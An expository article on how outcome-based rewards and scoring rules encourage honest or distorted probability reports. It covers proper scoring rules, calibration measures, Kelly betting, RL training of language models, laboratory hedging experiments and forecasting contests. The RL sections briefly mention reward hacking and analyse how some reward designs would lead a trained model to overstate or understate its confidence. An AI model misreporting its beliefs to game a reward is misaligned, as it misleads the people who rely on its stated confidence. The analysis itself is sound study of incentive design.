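# Outcome-contingent rewards and hedging behaviour in AI systems trained on realized results

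## How a reward can favour or punish an honest report

An outcome-contingent reward is a payment or training signal that depends on what happened, regardless of the quality of the reasoning or report that came before. Examples include a trader's share of the profits and a lawyer's fee that is due only if the client wins. Developers of AI systems similarly train language models (programs that write text piece by piece using learned probabilities) on whether a forecast came true, a mathematics answer was right, a set of trades made money, or the user got the job done. These rewards are attractive because nobody has to grade the reasoning, and a persuasive argument for the wrong answer gets no reward. But some of them favour overstating confidence over reporting it candidly, and others favour understating it.

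Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a weather forecaster often finds it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather, and so may end up "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a scoring scheme that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". He doubted that any scheme could do this in general, but thought his did for probability forecasts.

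### Belief, report, action and payment

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. An AI system believes the event has a 70% chance of happening. Its report is the probability it states when asked, and its action is how many contracts it buys, if any. The payment is the rule that converts the report or the action into a reward once the result is known.

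*Heckerthoughts* (Heckerman, 2023) treats an expert's report as a decision. The expert chooses which probabilities to state, then receives a utility that depends on the statement and on what happens. On this view, the same expert, without any change in character, may do best by reporting honestly under some rewards and by misreporting under others.

Heckerman describes a way to measure a person's belief by asking whether an event is more or less likely than a spinner stopping in a shaded region, then adjusting the region until the two seem equally likely. If a language model is asked the same question, its answer is itself a report. Researchers therefore have to infer a model's belief indirectly, as roughly the probability that would best explain its choices when it has nothing to gain from a misstatement.

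Hedging means lowering one's exposure to a bad result. A forecaster can do this by shading a report, which means stating a probability different from the one they believe because the stated one earns a higher or safer reward. A system that assigns an event a 70% probability but reports 60% has shaded towards caution. Reporting 100% would also be shading, but it would not be a hedge because it raises the exposure. A forecaster can also hedge by dividing stakes or answers over several possibilities so that one is likely to be rewarded, or by using vague wording such as "a serious possibility", which is compatible with almost any outcome. Some authors use the word more narrowly. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) uses it to mean exaggerating one's uncertainty in a forecast. Variance exploitation is the opposite of hedging, in which a system chooses riskier actions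 because the reward counts good extremes more than bad ones.

### Scoring a stated probability

Write *p* for the belief, *q* for the report, and *x* for the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The Brier score is the squared difference (*q* − *x*)². Lower is better, and its negative serves as a reward. (Brier's original version added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles the number.) A forecaster with belief *p* who reports *q* expects to lose

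*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report. The term before it is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so reporting the true belief earns a higher expected reward than any other report. A scoring rule is proper if the true belief does at least as well as any other report, and strictly proper if it does better than every other report. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

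Now take a rule that looks just as sensible and pays the forecaster the probability placed on the actual result: *q* if the event happens, 1 − *q* if it does not. The expected payment under this linear score is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*,

a straight line in *q*. For any belief above one half the line slopes upwards, and the best report is 1. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a version with three kinds of weather. A forecaster who believes in 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain expects 0.54 from saying so and 0.70 from announcing certain sunshine.

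The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. If the forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is *p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope with respect to *q*, *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), is zero only at *q* = *p*. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so that point is the maximum and the score is strictly proper. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats false certainty. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens receives an infinite loss, compared with a loss of 1 under the Brier score.

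The table below shows the expected rewards for a belief of 0.7. The last column is the zero-one score, which gives 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated more likely occurs, and 0.5 for a forecast of 0.5.

| Report | Brier reward | Logarithmic score | Linear score | Zero-one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | −0.22 | −0.632 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
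| 0.8 | −0.22 | −0.639 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.765 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove a theorem that covers all such rules at once. Draw any strictly convex curve *G*, a bowl shape, over the interval from 0 to 1. When the forecaster reports *q*, draw the tangent to the curve at *q*. Pay the height of that tangent at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it does not:

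*S*(*q*, 1) = *G*(*q*) + (1 − *q*)*G*′(*q*) and *S*(*q*, 0) = *G*(*q*) − *qG*′(*q*).

A forecaster with belief *p* then expects a reward equal to the tangent's height at *p*. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the forecaster's expected reward reaches *G*(*p*) only if they report *p*. Conversely, the theorem shows that every strictly proper rule comes from such a curve, apart from some technical exceptions. The curve *q*² − *q* gives the Brier reward, and *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*) gives the logarithmic score.

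The more sharply *G* curves, the more expected reward a forecaster loses by misreporting. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that a small misreport lowers the expected reward by about half the squared error times the second derivative of *G*. For the Brier score that derivative is 2 everywhere, so reporting 0.6 instead of an honest 0.7 loses 0.01, on a scale where the worst possible forecast loses 1. This incentive is weak. Strict propriety guarantees that an honest report has the highest expected reward, but the margin may be too small to outweigh some other small reason to sound bold or careful. Under the logarithmic score the derivative is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which grows very large near 0 and 1. A designer can also make the curvature large at one end only. For an earthquake forecaster, MacKay suggests a reward of 1 − *q* whatever happens, plus ln *q* if an earthquake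 strikes. The expected reward, 1 − *q* + *p* ln *q*, again peaks at *q* = *p*, and it separates a forecast of one in ten from one in a million far more strongly than the Brier score does.

The zero-one column shows a milder failure. Every report above 0.5 gets the same reward, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. No report has a higher expected reward than the honest one, but some dishonest reports match it. Some rules in practical use share this weakness. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) analyses a family of weather scores that includes one now popular for judging the rainfall forecasts of machine-learning models. When such a score grades a whole probability distribution, a badly wrong distribution can score the same as the one the forecaster believes, if both fall on the same side of certain thresholds taken from the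 local climate.

Even a strictly proper score no longer encourages honest reports if the employer ties pay to it in the wrong way. Paying a fixed multiple of the score, plus a constant, preserves the incentive to be honest, but MacKay warns that paying a bonus when the score passes a threshold does not. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and earns a bonus if the squared error is below 0.05. An honest report of 0.7 never earns the bonus, because its error is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A report of 0.8 has an error of 0.04 if the event happens, so the forecaster expects it to earn the bonus with a probability of 70%.

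### Why calibration makes a poor reward

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a forecaster is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups forecasts with similar stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and observed frequency across the groups. ECE is an appealing basis for a reward because it appears to measure honesty directly.

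Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show how a calibration measure can favour a constant forecast over an honest one. Suppose the true chances of many events are scattered between one third and two thirds, and events are grouped by forecast. A forecaster who knows each chance and reports it exactly will hardly ever state the same number twice, so nearly every group contains a single event, and the gap between the forecast and a result of 0 or 1 is at least one third. A forecaster who always says 50% has one large group, and its gap shrinks towards zero as events accumulate. Using coarser groups does not fix this. Hartline and colleagues found that a constant forecast matches or beats the honest one on all the calibration measures known before theirs.

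A constant forecast can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. In an illustration by Brier, rain fell on three occasions out of ten. Ten identical forecasts of 30% would have had no calibration error, but would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The weather service's forecasts, which distinguished wet days from dry ones, scored 0.19. MacKay explains that the average Brier score has three parts: the unavoidable uncertainty of the events, a penalty for miscalibration, and a credit for separating likely events from unlikely ones, which a reward for calibration alone omits.

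Hartline and colleagues repair ECE for the case in which the forecaster submits all the forecasts together. They split the forecasts in two at a random boundary, square the total error on each side, and average over boundaries, so that honest reports minimize the expected error. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when results arrive one at a time, no measure that can tell calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones is exactly truthful, because later forecasts can cover up earlier bad luck. For example, if 53 of 100 events forecast at 50% have happened, a forecaster can say 50% for six more events that are certain not to happen, and exactly half of the 106 events will have happened. ECE is therefore useful to an outsider checking forecasts made for some other reward, but risky as the reward itself.

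### What a bet gives away

When the system bets, its reward also depends on the price. At a belief of 70%, a contract priced at 60 cents has an expected payoff of 70 cents and an expected profit of 10 cents. If the system is paid its profit and a rule caps the stake at $100, it does best to stake the full $100, for an expected gain of about $16.70, because expected profit is proportional to the stake. It should also stake the full $100 at a belief of 61% or 99%. Below 60%, it should buy the opposite contract at 40 cents, again up to the cap. The bet therefore shows an observer only whether the belief is above or below 60%, which makes profit under a cap similar to the zero-one score.

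Without the cap, the system that maximizes expected profit stakes everything it has. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) points out that over many such bets the probability of bankruptcy approaches 1. Ten rounds of the contract at these odds would multiply wealth by 4.7 on average, with a 2.8% chance of ending with 165 times the starting sum and a 97.2% chance of ending with nothing.

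Suppose instead that the reward is the logarithm of final wealth. A stake of a fraction *f* multiplies wealth by 1 + 2*f*/3 if the event happens and by 1 − *f* if it does not, so the expected reward is

0.7 ln(1 + 2*f*/3) + 0.3 ln(1 − *f*),

which is greatest at *f* = 0.25. The general formula is (belief − price)/(1 − price), here 0.1/0.4. This is the Kelly fraction, after a researcher at Bell Labs who derived it in 1956. The system now puts a quarter of its wealth at risk and keeps the rest in cash, and the size of the bet discloses the belief: a stake of 25% at a price of 0.6 can only come from a belief of 0.7. The connection with the logarithmic score is exact. The expected growth in log wealth, about 0.022 per round, equals the gap between the logarithmic scores for reports of 0.7 and 0.6.

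An observer can infer the belief from the stake only if they know that the bettor follows the full Kelly formula. Many bettors stake a fixed part of the Kelly fraction to be safe, and Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that such a bettor behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is closer to the price. Betting data therefore cannot show whether a stake of 12.5% comes from a bettor with a belief of 0.7 who stakes half the Kelly fraction or one with a belief of 0.65 who stakes all of it.

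A logarithmic reward is concave, meaning that each further dollar of wealth adds less reward than the last, so a wider spread of results lowers the expected reward. A convex reward curves the other way, so a wider spread raises the expected reward. The simplest convex reward counts gains and ignores losses, much like a fund manager's share of the profits. If the system stakes all its wealth on the contract, it has a 70% chance of gaining two thirds of that wealth, which gives an expected reward of 0.47. If it stakes everything on a fair coin toss at even money, it has a 50% chance of doubling its wealth, which gives an expected reward of 0.50. This reward therefore favours the coin toss, which has no expected profit, over the contract, which has a substantial one.

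A threshold has the same effect, more crudely. Suppose the system receives a bonus only if its wealth doubles. One purchase of the contract can multiply wealth by at most 1.67, too little to earn the bonus, while the coin toss earns it half the time. Two purchases in a row succeed with a probability of 0.49, still slightly below the coin's 0.5. Over a long enough series of bets, the contract's advantage would begin to show, so the harm depends on how soon the system must reach the threshold.

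### How training turns a reward into behaviour

Developers use reinforcement learning to turn these payments into changes in a language model. The model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and produces several answers, which vary because each involves random draws. A checking program gives each answer a reward, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the answers with higher rewards a little more probable, and repeats the process with another prompt. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the adjustment as θ ← θ + ηĝ(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, ĝ for an estimate of the direction in which average reward rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. The trained rule that turns a prompt into an answer is called the policy. When a program can check the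 results, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the aim of reinforcement learning post-training as maximizing expected reward while keeping the model close to a reference version of itself. Staying close to the reference helps prevent garbled language and reward hacking, in which a model collects reward in ways its developers did not intend.

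Standard training is neutral to risk in the reward because its objective uses the expected reward. Suppose one answer always earns 0.5 and another earns 1 or 0 with equal chances. The policy's expected reward is the sum of each answer's probability times its average reward, so these two answers count equally despite their different spreads. Updates from the riskier answer are noisier, but the noise does not favour any direction, and the condition about staying close to the reference model does not involve the rewards. A learner that is neutral to risk in the reward need not be neutral to risk in wealth or success in the world. If its reward is the logarithm of its wealth, the best policy stakes 25%, whereas if it receives a bonus for doubling its wealth, the best policy tosses the coin.

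Researchers who want a different attitude to risk have to build it into the training objective. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average reward with a formula based on exponential utility, (1/β) ln E[exp(β × reward)], where E denotes the average. The result approaches the ordinary average as β approaches zero, the best possible reward as β becomes large and positive, and the worst as β becomes large and negative. The safe answer is worth 0.50 whatever the value of β, while the answer that earns 1 or 0 with equal probability is worth 0.72 at β = 2 and 0.28 at β = −2. The paper uses positive values to make a model explore. *RiskPO* (2025) instead uses a risk-averse objective to keep models from becoming overconfident too early.

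Training also differs from paying a person because it strengthens whichever reports scored well, whereas a person can read the scoring rule, consult a belief and decide what to say. Under a Brier reward, the reports that score well are those that match how often such events happen, given the information available to the model, so the reward encourages both accuracy and candour. Hartline and colleagues make the same distinction between a measure for identifying the best predictor and one for eliciting a subjective belief. The reward alone does not show whether training has improved the model's belief or only what it reports.

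Rewarding several attempts together also changes the best policy, even when each attempt is simply marked right or wrong. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability *q* when the chance that "yes" is correct is 0.7. With one attempt, its expected reward is the linear score from the table, so it should always answer "yes". If it instead makes two independent attempts and earns the reward when either is right, it fails with probability 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*². This is the expected Brier loss, which is smallest at *q* = 0.7, so the best policy is to answer "yes" with probability equal to the model's belief that "yes" is correct. With three attempts, the best policy spreads the answers further, to about 60% "yes" and 40% "no".

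The update rule can introduce its own bias. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm, maximizes the average probability of a correct answer. It also shows that the popular GRPO (group relative policy optimization) maximizes something close to the arcsine of the square root of that probability. In its standard form, set out in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), GRPO divides by the spread of rewards among several answers to one prompt.

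### Predictions for the cases

If this account is right, people and models should report close to what they believe when each forecast is rewarded separately with a fixed multiple of a strictly proper score. People who dislike risk may still shade their reports towards the middle, since losing a dollar hurts them more than gaining one pleases them, but a model under standard training has no such reason. Rewarding only right answers should produce the most likely answer but let the stated confidence drift, because the reward doesn't depend on it. Rewarding profit with a cap on stakes should produce full stakes whether the edge is small or large. Smaller stakes, in proportion to the edge, would suggest that the reward is concave.

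Variance exploitation should occur when the reward ignores losses or starts at a threshold, and should be worst when time is short or the agent is behind. Models are likely to spread their answers when several attempts are scored as one. Hedging or gambling is most informative when none of these conditions holds, because the cause must then be a biased update or habits from earlier training that the reward has not yet removed.

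## Laboratory subjects paid for both forecasts and bets

Economists often pay laboratory subjects twice, once for how a game or a bet turns out and once for the accuracy of a forecast about it. They want the forecast to show what the subject believed when choosing. Many use the Brier score, which they call the quadratic scoring rule. Under this rule, an honest forecast is best for someone who cares only about the average payment, but most people also care how widely the payment can vary.

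### How dislike of risk shades a report

Suppose a subject believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and will receive one dollar minus the Brier score. A report of *q* then pays 1 − (1 − *q*)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − *q*² dollars if it does not. An honest report pays 91 cents or 51 cents. A report of 0.65 pays 88 cents or 58 cents, which narrows the gap from 40 cents to 30 and lowers the average payment by only a quarter of a cent.

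Square-root utility is a common way to describe a person who dislikes risk. It values *x* dollars at √*x*, so the first dollar is worth as much as the next three together. A subject with this utility, counting only the money from the experiment, chooses the *q* that maximizes

0.7√(1 − (1 − *q*)²) + 0.3√(1 − *q*²),

which is about 0.65. If the subject also holds a bet that pays a dollar when the event happens, the first square root becomes √(2 − (1 − *q*)²), and the best report falls to about 0.58. The bet already makes the subject well off if the event happens, so extra money matters more if it does not, and a lower report moves money there. A bet that paid a dollar when the event failed to happen would push the best report up to about 0.74. Experimenters usually keep the word "hedging" for the shift that the bet causes, and treat the move from 0.70 to 0.65 as ordinary caution within the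 forecasting task.

Armantier and Treich (2010) prove in *Eliciting Beliefs* that risk-averse people report probabilities closer to one half than their true beliefs under every proper scoring rule that pays the same for a report of 0.5 whatever happens. Lowering the payments does not necessarily reduce this bias. With square-root utility, for example, multiplying or dividing all payments by ten leaves the best report at 0.65.

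Armantier and Treich find that when people can choose how much to bet, their best report stays the same over a range of beliefs. This happens because raising the report slightly works like buying contracts on the event at a price equal to the report. At a report of 0.7, each such contract gains 30 cents if the event happens and loses 70 cents if it does not. If a dealer sells the same contract for 60 cents, raising the report is cheaper than buying from the dealer below 0.6 and more expensive above it, so the subject should never report more than 0.6. A subject with square-root utility should therefore report exactly 0.6 at a belief of either 0.7 or 0.8, and buy about 0.4 contracts in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

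In the experiment, subjects forecast the results of rolling two ten-sided dice. Reports were significantly lower when subjects had a stake in the event, and the more a subject bet on an event, the more biased the report tended to be. Higher forecast payments increased the bias, while unpaid forecasts were less biased but noisier.

### Two games with and without a chance to hedge

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, tested whether people hedge a bet with a forecast when they can. They ran nine treatments with 282 students in London and Copenhagen. In some treatments they paid students for both the game and the forecast, while in others they paid for only one, chosen at random, at double the exchange rate, so that a good result in one task could not make up for a bad one in the other.

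Sixty students played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. If the first mover defects, both players get 10 points. If both cooperate, they get 14 each, but if only the first mover cooperates, the first mover gets 7 and the second 17. Cooperating first is a bet that the other player will cooperate too, and it has the higher expected payoff if the chance of that is above 3/7. Each student chose what to do as second mover, guessed how many of the nine others in the session had cooperated in that role, and then chose what to do as first mover. Students could earn up to 15 points for the guess under a Brier-type rule. A student who planned to cooperate first could insure against the second mover defecting by guessing a low number.

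Blanco and colleagues found no sign of hedging. Of the 30 students paid for both tasks, 16 cooperated as first movers, compared with 17 of the 30 paid for one. The cooperators' average guesses were 6.13 and 6.18, respectively. No student mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards, although 8 of the 30 paid for both tasks said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce the risk of the guess itself. But the incentive to hedge was weak. At common levels of risk aversion, it would have changed the best choice only over a narrow range of beliefs. *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* (Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues, 2008), an earlier version of the study, covered only this game and an investment problem with similar payoffs, and concluded that hedging was not a serious concern.

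They then designed a game to make hedging as obvious as possible. Two players each chose X or Y. If they chose different letters, the one with X got 16 points and the one with Y got 14; otherwise both got nothing. Each player also guessed the other's choice on a ten-step scale from "strongly X" to "strongly Y", and a guess at either end earned 15 points if right and nothing if wrong. The payoff was roughly linear in stated confidence, which encouraged extreme guesses but made hedging easier to detect.

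A player who chose X and guessed "strongly X" was certain of at least 15 points, because they got 16 from the game if the other player chose Y, or 15 from the guess if the other player chose X. A player who chose Y and guessed "strongly X" got either 29 points or nothing.

Among the 40 students paid for both tasks, 13 (32.5%) chose a hedging combination, compared with 12 of the 74 (16.2%) paid for one randomly chosen task. The difference was borderline statistically significant (*p* = 0.058 on one test and 0.048 on another). The questionnaires give stronger evidence of hedging. Fifteen of the 40 explained the hedge in their own words, and 11 of those had used it. Only 2 of the other 74 described a hedging opportunity, and neither had chosen a hedging combination.

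Some students who saw the hedge turned it down. A few were happy to take the risk. Others expected most people to hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y and guessed "strongly X", hoping for the 29 points. Paying for both tasks had changed these students' choices and their beliefs about other players, even though they did not hedge.

Hedging depended heavily on the design of the experiment. When students could only guess X or Y, without giving a degree of confidence, the two payment schemes produced almost the same choices, though some students still described the hedge. When the experimenters added a safe option to the guessing task, many students took it, even though the hedge was better, and hedging almost vanished. Blanco and colleagues conclude that hedging is a problem mainly when the opportunity is prominent and the incentive strong. Their data fit this conclusion, but the two games differ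 in too many ways to separate the effect of prominence from that of incentive.

### Random task payment and lottery tickets

Paying for one randomly chosen task works because the subject never receives both payments. In the example with square-root utility, the best report rises from 0.58 to 0.65 because the bet no longer affects the value of the forecast payment. It does not rise to 0.70, since the forecast payment is still risky.

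This remedy also relies on people treating the random draw as the theory assumes. Four students in the one-task treatments of the coordination game, and six more in related treatments, made sure that exactly one of their two answers would be right. This gave them a known 50% chance of winning something, which they preferred to relying on a guess about another person. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion.

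Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, address the risk in the forecast payment itself by rewarding forecasts with a chance to win a fixed prize. After the result is known, the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the subject wins if the squared error is below it, so the chance of winning is 1 minus the Brier score. There are only two possible payments, so anyone who prefers the larger one should maximize the chance of getting it, whatever their attitude to risk. At a belief of 0.7, the honest report wins with probability 79%, the highest chance of any report.

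Hossain and Okui asked 153 students in Japan for the probability that a ball drawn from an urn of known contents would be a certain colour. Reports were closer to the true probability under the lottery-ticket rule than under the quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) found the same in a near replication that gave each subject only one of the two rules.

*Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) describes another approach, which adjusts the cash payment to the person's utility function. For square-root utility, this means paying the square of the usual amount. The experimenter must know the utility function, and the method still fails if people give small probabilities too much weight when making decisions.

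Lottery tickets do not solve the problem of an outside bet, as Hossain and Okui acknowledge. They can make it worse. Suppose the subject with square-root utility holds the one-dollar bet on the event and the lottery prize is also a dollar. Winning the prize adds √2 − 1, or about 0.41, to the subject's utility if the event happens, but a full 1 if it does not. The best report is then

(0.7 × 0.41)/(0.7 × 0.41 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 0.49,

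further from the belief than the 0.58 under cash payment. An experimenter who controls the bet can restore honest reporting by paying at random for either the bet or the lottery tickets. If the stake lies outside the experiment, as when a voter forecasts an election, that option is missing. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, explains that the standard methods then cannot identify the belief, and proposes a follow-up choice that shows only whether the report was too high or too low.

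### Telling people how the rule pays

The lottery-ticket rule should produce honest reports from people who understand it. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn. Participants saw the chance that it had chosen red, such as 8 in 10, and were asked to report it, with an $8 prize at stake. Any number other than the one displayed counted as a false report. Every group saw a statement that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, but some groups learned more than others about the payment rule.

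| Information about the payment rule | False reports, all rounds | When the chance was 50% | When it was 20, 30, 70 or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Verbal description only | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Each group had about 60 participants. Full information nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the additional false reports erred towards 50%. Only 15% of fully informed participants reported the displayed chance in all ten rounds, compared with half of those without details. Another group learned its chances of winning only after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

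False reports may have appealed to participants because they made the chances of winning more even across the two outcomes. At a true chance of 80%, an honest report wins with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. A report of 70% wins with probability 91% if the urn is red and 51% if it is blue. The false report gives up 5 points on red and gains 15 on blue, but red is four times as likely, so the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. On an $8 prize, that costs 8 cents, so the incentive to report honestly is weak, as it is with the Brier score. The calculator, which combined the two chances for any belief and report, removed only part of the effect. Risk aversion is an unlikely cause, because the rule should neutralize it and participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their false reports.

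Copying a displayed number is unusually easy, so the low error rate without details of the payment rule may not carry over to harder forecasts. But the pull towards the centre appeared in harder tasks too. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which people solve addition problems and state their chance of coming first in a group of four. Without details of the payment rule, men put their chance 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. With details, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A researcher using the reports made with details would have missed the difference in confidence.

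### What carries over to a trained model

Standard training is risk-neutral, so a language model that assigns an event a probability of 0.7 does best by reporting 0.7, whether the developer rewards it with the Brier score or with a lottery based on that score. The model also doesn't read a table of payoffs during training, so it could misjudge one only if its prompt described the reward.

A second reward that depends on the same event distorts the report only under certain conditions. Armantier and Treich point out that a proper rule remains proper when a bonus that depends only on the event is added. If a model receives 1 minus the Brier score plus a fixed bonus of 1 when the event happens, it gets the bonus whatever it reports, so 0.7 is still the best report. If the developer instead takes the square root of the total, the best report is 0.58, the same as the human subject's. If the developer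 caps the total at 1, the model earns the full reward whenever the event happens, so its forecast affects the reward only when the event doesn't happen, and the best report is 0. If the developer counts the forecast score only when the event happens, the best report is 1.

Scoring forecasts and bets in separate training episodes would prevent the bonus from distorting the report in these cases, much as random task payment does in the laboratory. Separate episodes would not help if the report set the size of the bet. Suppose the model must buy *q* contracts at 60 cents each when it reports *q*, and its reward is the Brier reward plus the profit. At a belief of 0.7, the expected profit is 0.1*q*, and a report of 0.75 maximizes the expected reward. The model overstates its belief because it buys more of a profitable contract when it reports a higher probability.

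## Forecasting contests that pay only the winner

Organizers of forecasting contests usually score every entrant with a proper rule such as the Brier score, add up the scores, and give a prize only to the entrant with the best total. Netflix, for example, offered $1 million to the team whose algorithm best predicted how users would rate films. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that this format is appealing because a large prize attracts publicity and one payment costs less to administer than many small ones. But the prize is not a fixed multiple of the score, so the scoring rule no longer guarantees that honest reporting is an entrant's best strategy.

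### Ten forecasters and one event

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening. The one with the lowest squared error wins, and the organizer breaks ties at random. If all ten report 0.7, each wins with probability 10%. If nine report 0.7 and the tenth reports 1, the tenth has a squared error of 0 when the event happens, against 0.09 for the others, and so wins with probability 70%. Reporting 1 raises the tenth forecaster's expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.30, but a contest that pays only the winner has no penalty for a bad score.

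Against nine honest rivals, a report of 0.71 would win as often as a report of 1. Forecasters have reason to go all the way to 1 only because their rivals exaggerate too. In *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) work out what happens in equilibrium when all the forecasters share a belief and know that they do. In the example, seven report 1 and three report 0, and each wins with probability 10%. A forecaster who switched from 1 to 0 would win with probability 7.5%, and one who switched from 0 to 1 with probability 8.75%. One who went back to 0.7 would never win, because somebody else would always be exactly right. The ten reports still average 0.7, so an outsider who sees them all can recover the shared belief, but one who sees only the winner's forecast learns nothing about it.

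This result requires more entrants than there are possible combinations of outcomes, so ten yes-or-no questions require more than 1,024 entrants and twenty require more than a million. Most contests have far fewer, and Frongillo and colleagues suspect that less extreme forecasts can do better in those contests.

### A bonus for coming first

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analyse a milder case, in which a forecaster cares about both a proper score and beating a rival. They show that such a forecaster should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

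A simple example shows why. Suppose the forecaster knows nothing about the rival's report and considers every number from 0 to 1 equally likely, whatever the result. A report of *q* then beats the rival with probability *q* if the event happens and 1 − *q* if it does not. This is the linear score again, which favours a report of 1 for any belief above one half. If the forecaster receives the Brier reward plus a bonus *b* for winning, the best report at a belief of *p* is

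*p* + *b*(2*p* − 1)/2,

up to the limits of 0 and 1. At a belief of 0.7, a bonus of 0.25 raises the best report to 0.75, and a bonus of 1 raises it to 0.90.

Exaggeration of this kind makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, as Lichtendahl and Winkler point out, but a decision maker who understands the incentive can correct for it. If the bonus is known to be 1, for example, the decision maker can infer a belief of 0.70 from a report of 0.90. But with that bonus, everyone with a belief of 0.75 or more reports 1, so the decision maker can't tell those beliefs apart.

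### How often the best forecaster wins

Even if everyone is honest, the prize may go to a lucky forecaster instead of a skilled one. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated contests with 300 entrants and 100 questions. Entrants' typical error in estimating the true probabilities ranged evenly from 0 for the best to 0.3 for the worst. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best never won. In contests between two entrants, however, the more skilled one usually won. An entrant with a typical error of 0.10 beat one with an error of 0.20 about 92% of the time.

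The paradox arises because the best forecasters make nearly the same predictions and get nearly the same scores, while weaker forecasters' scores vary more. Suppose all 100 events are fair coin tosses. A perfect forecaster always says 0.5 and gets a total squared error of exactly 25. A weaker forecaster who says 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected total of 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect one. Against 30 such rivals, the perfect forecaster comes first only about 1% of the time. With 400 questions, MacKay puts each weaker rival's chance at about 2%, so the perfect forecaster should beat all 30 a little over half the time. Skill therefore matters more relative to luck when a contest has more questions or fewer entrants.

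Aldous's result depends on some entrants being very accurate. More accurate entrants were more likely to win when even the best had a typical error of 0.1 or more, although the winners were still less concentrated among the top few than one might expect. The simulation also assumes that entrants make independent mistakes, but real forecasters read the same news and often make similar ones.

### Playing safe when ahead

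More questions do not guarantee honest reports either. Suppose a contest has 100 questions, and on each one a well-informed forecaster correctly gives one answer a 60% chance. The only rival knows nothing and always says 50%. If the informed forecaster reports honestly, they win when fewer than 45 of the favoured answers turn out wrong and tie at 45, which gives them about an 85% chance of the prize. If they hedge by reporting 55% instead, they still win with up to 47 wrong answers, which raises that chance to about 94%. Hedging worsens their expected score but makes them less likely to fall behind the rival.

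Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that the incentive to misreport can persist however many questions the contest has. In one of their cases, which has at least 32 questions, a forecaster who is 90% sure of each answer is more likely to win by reporting 70% when the others know nothing. But the gain can be tiny. With 32 questions and rivals who always say 50%, the same forecaster would win more than 99.9% of the time by reporting honestly.

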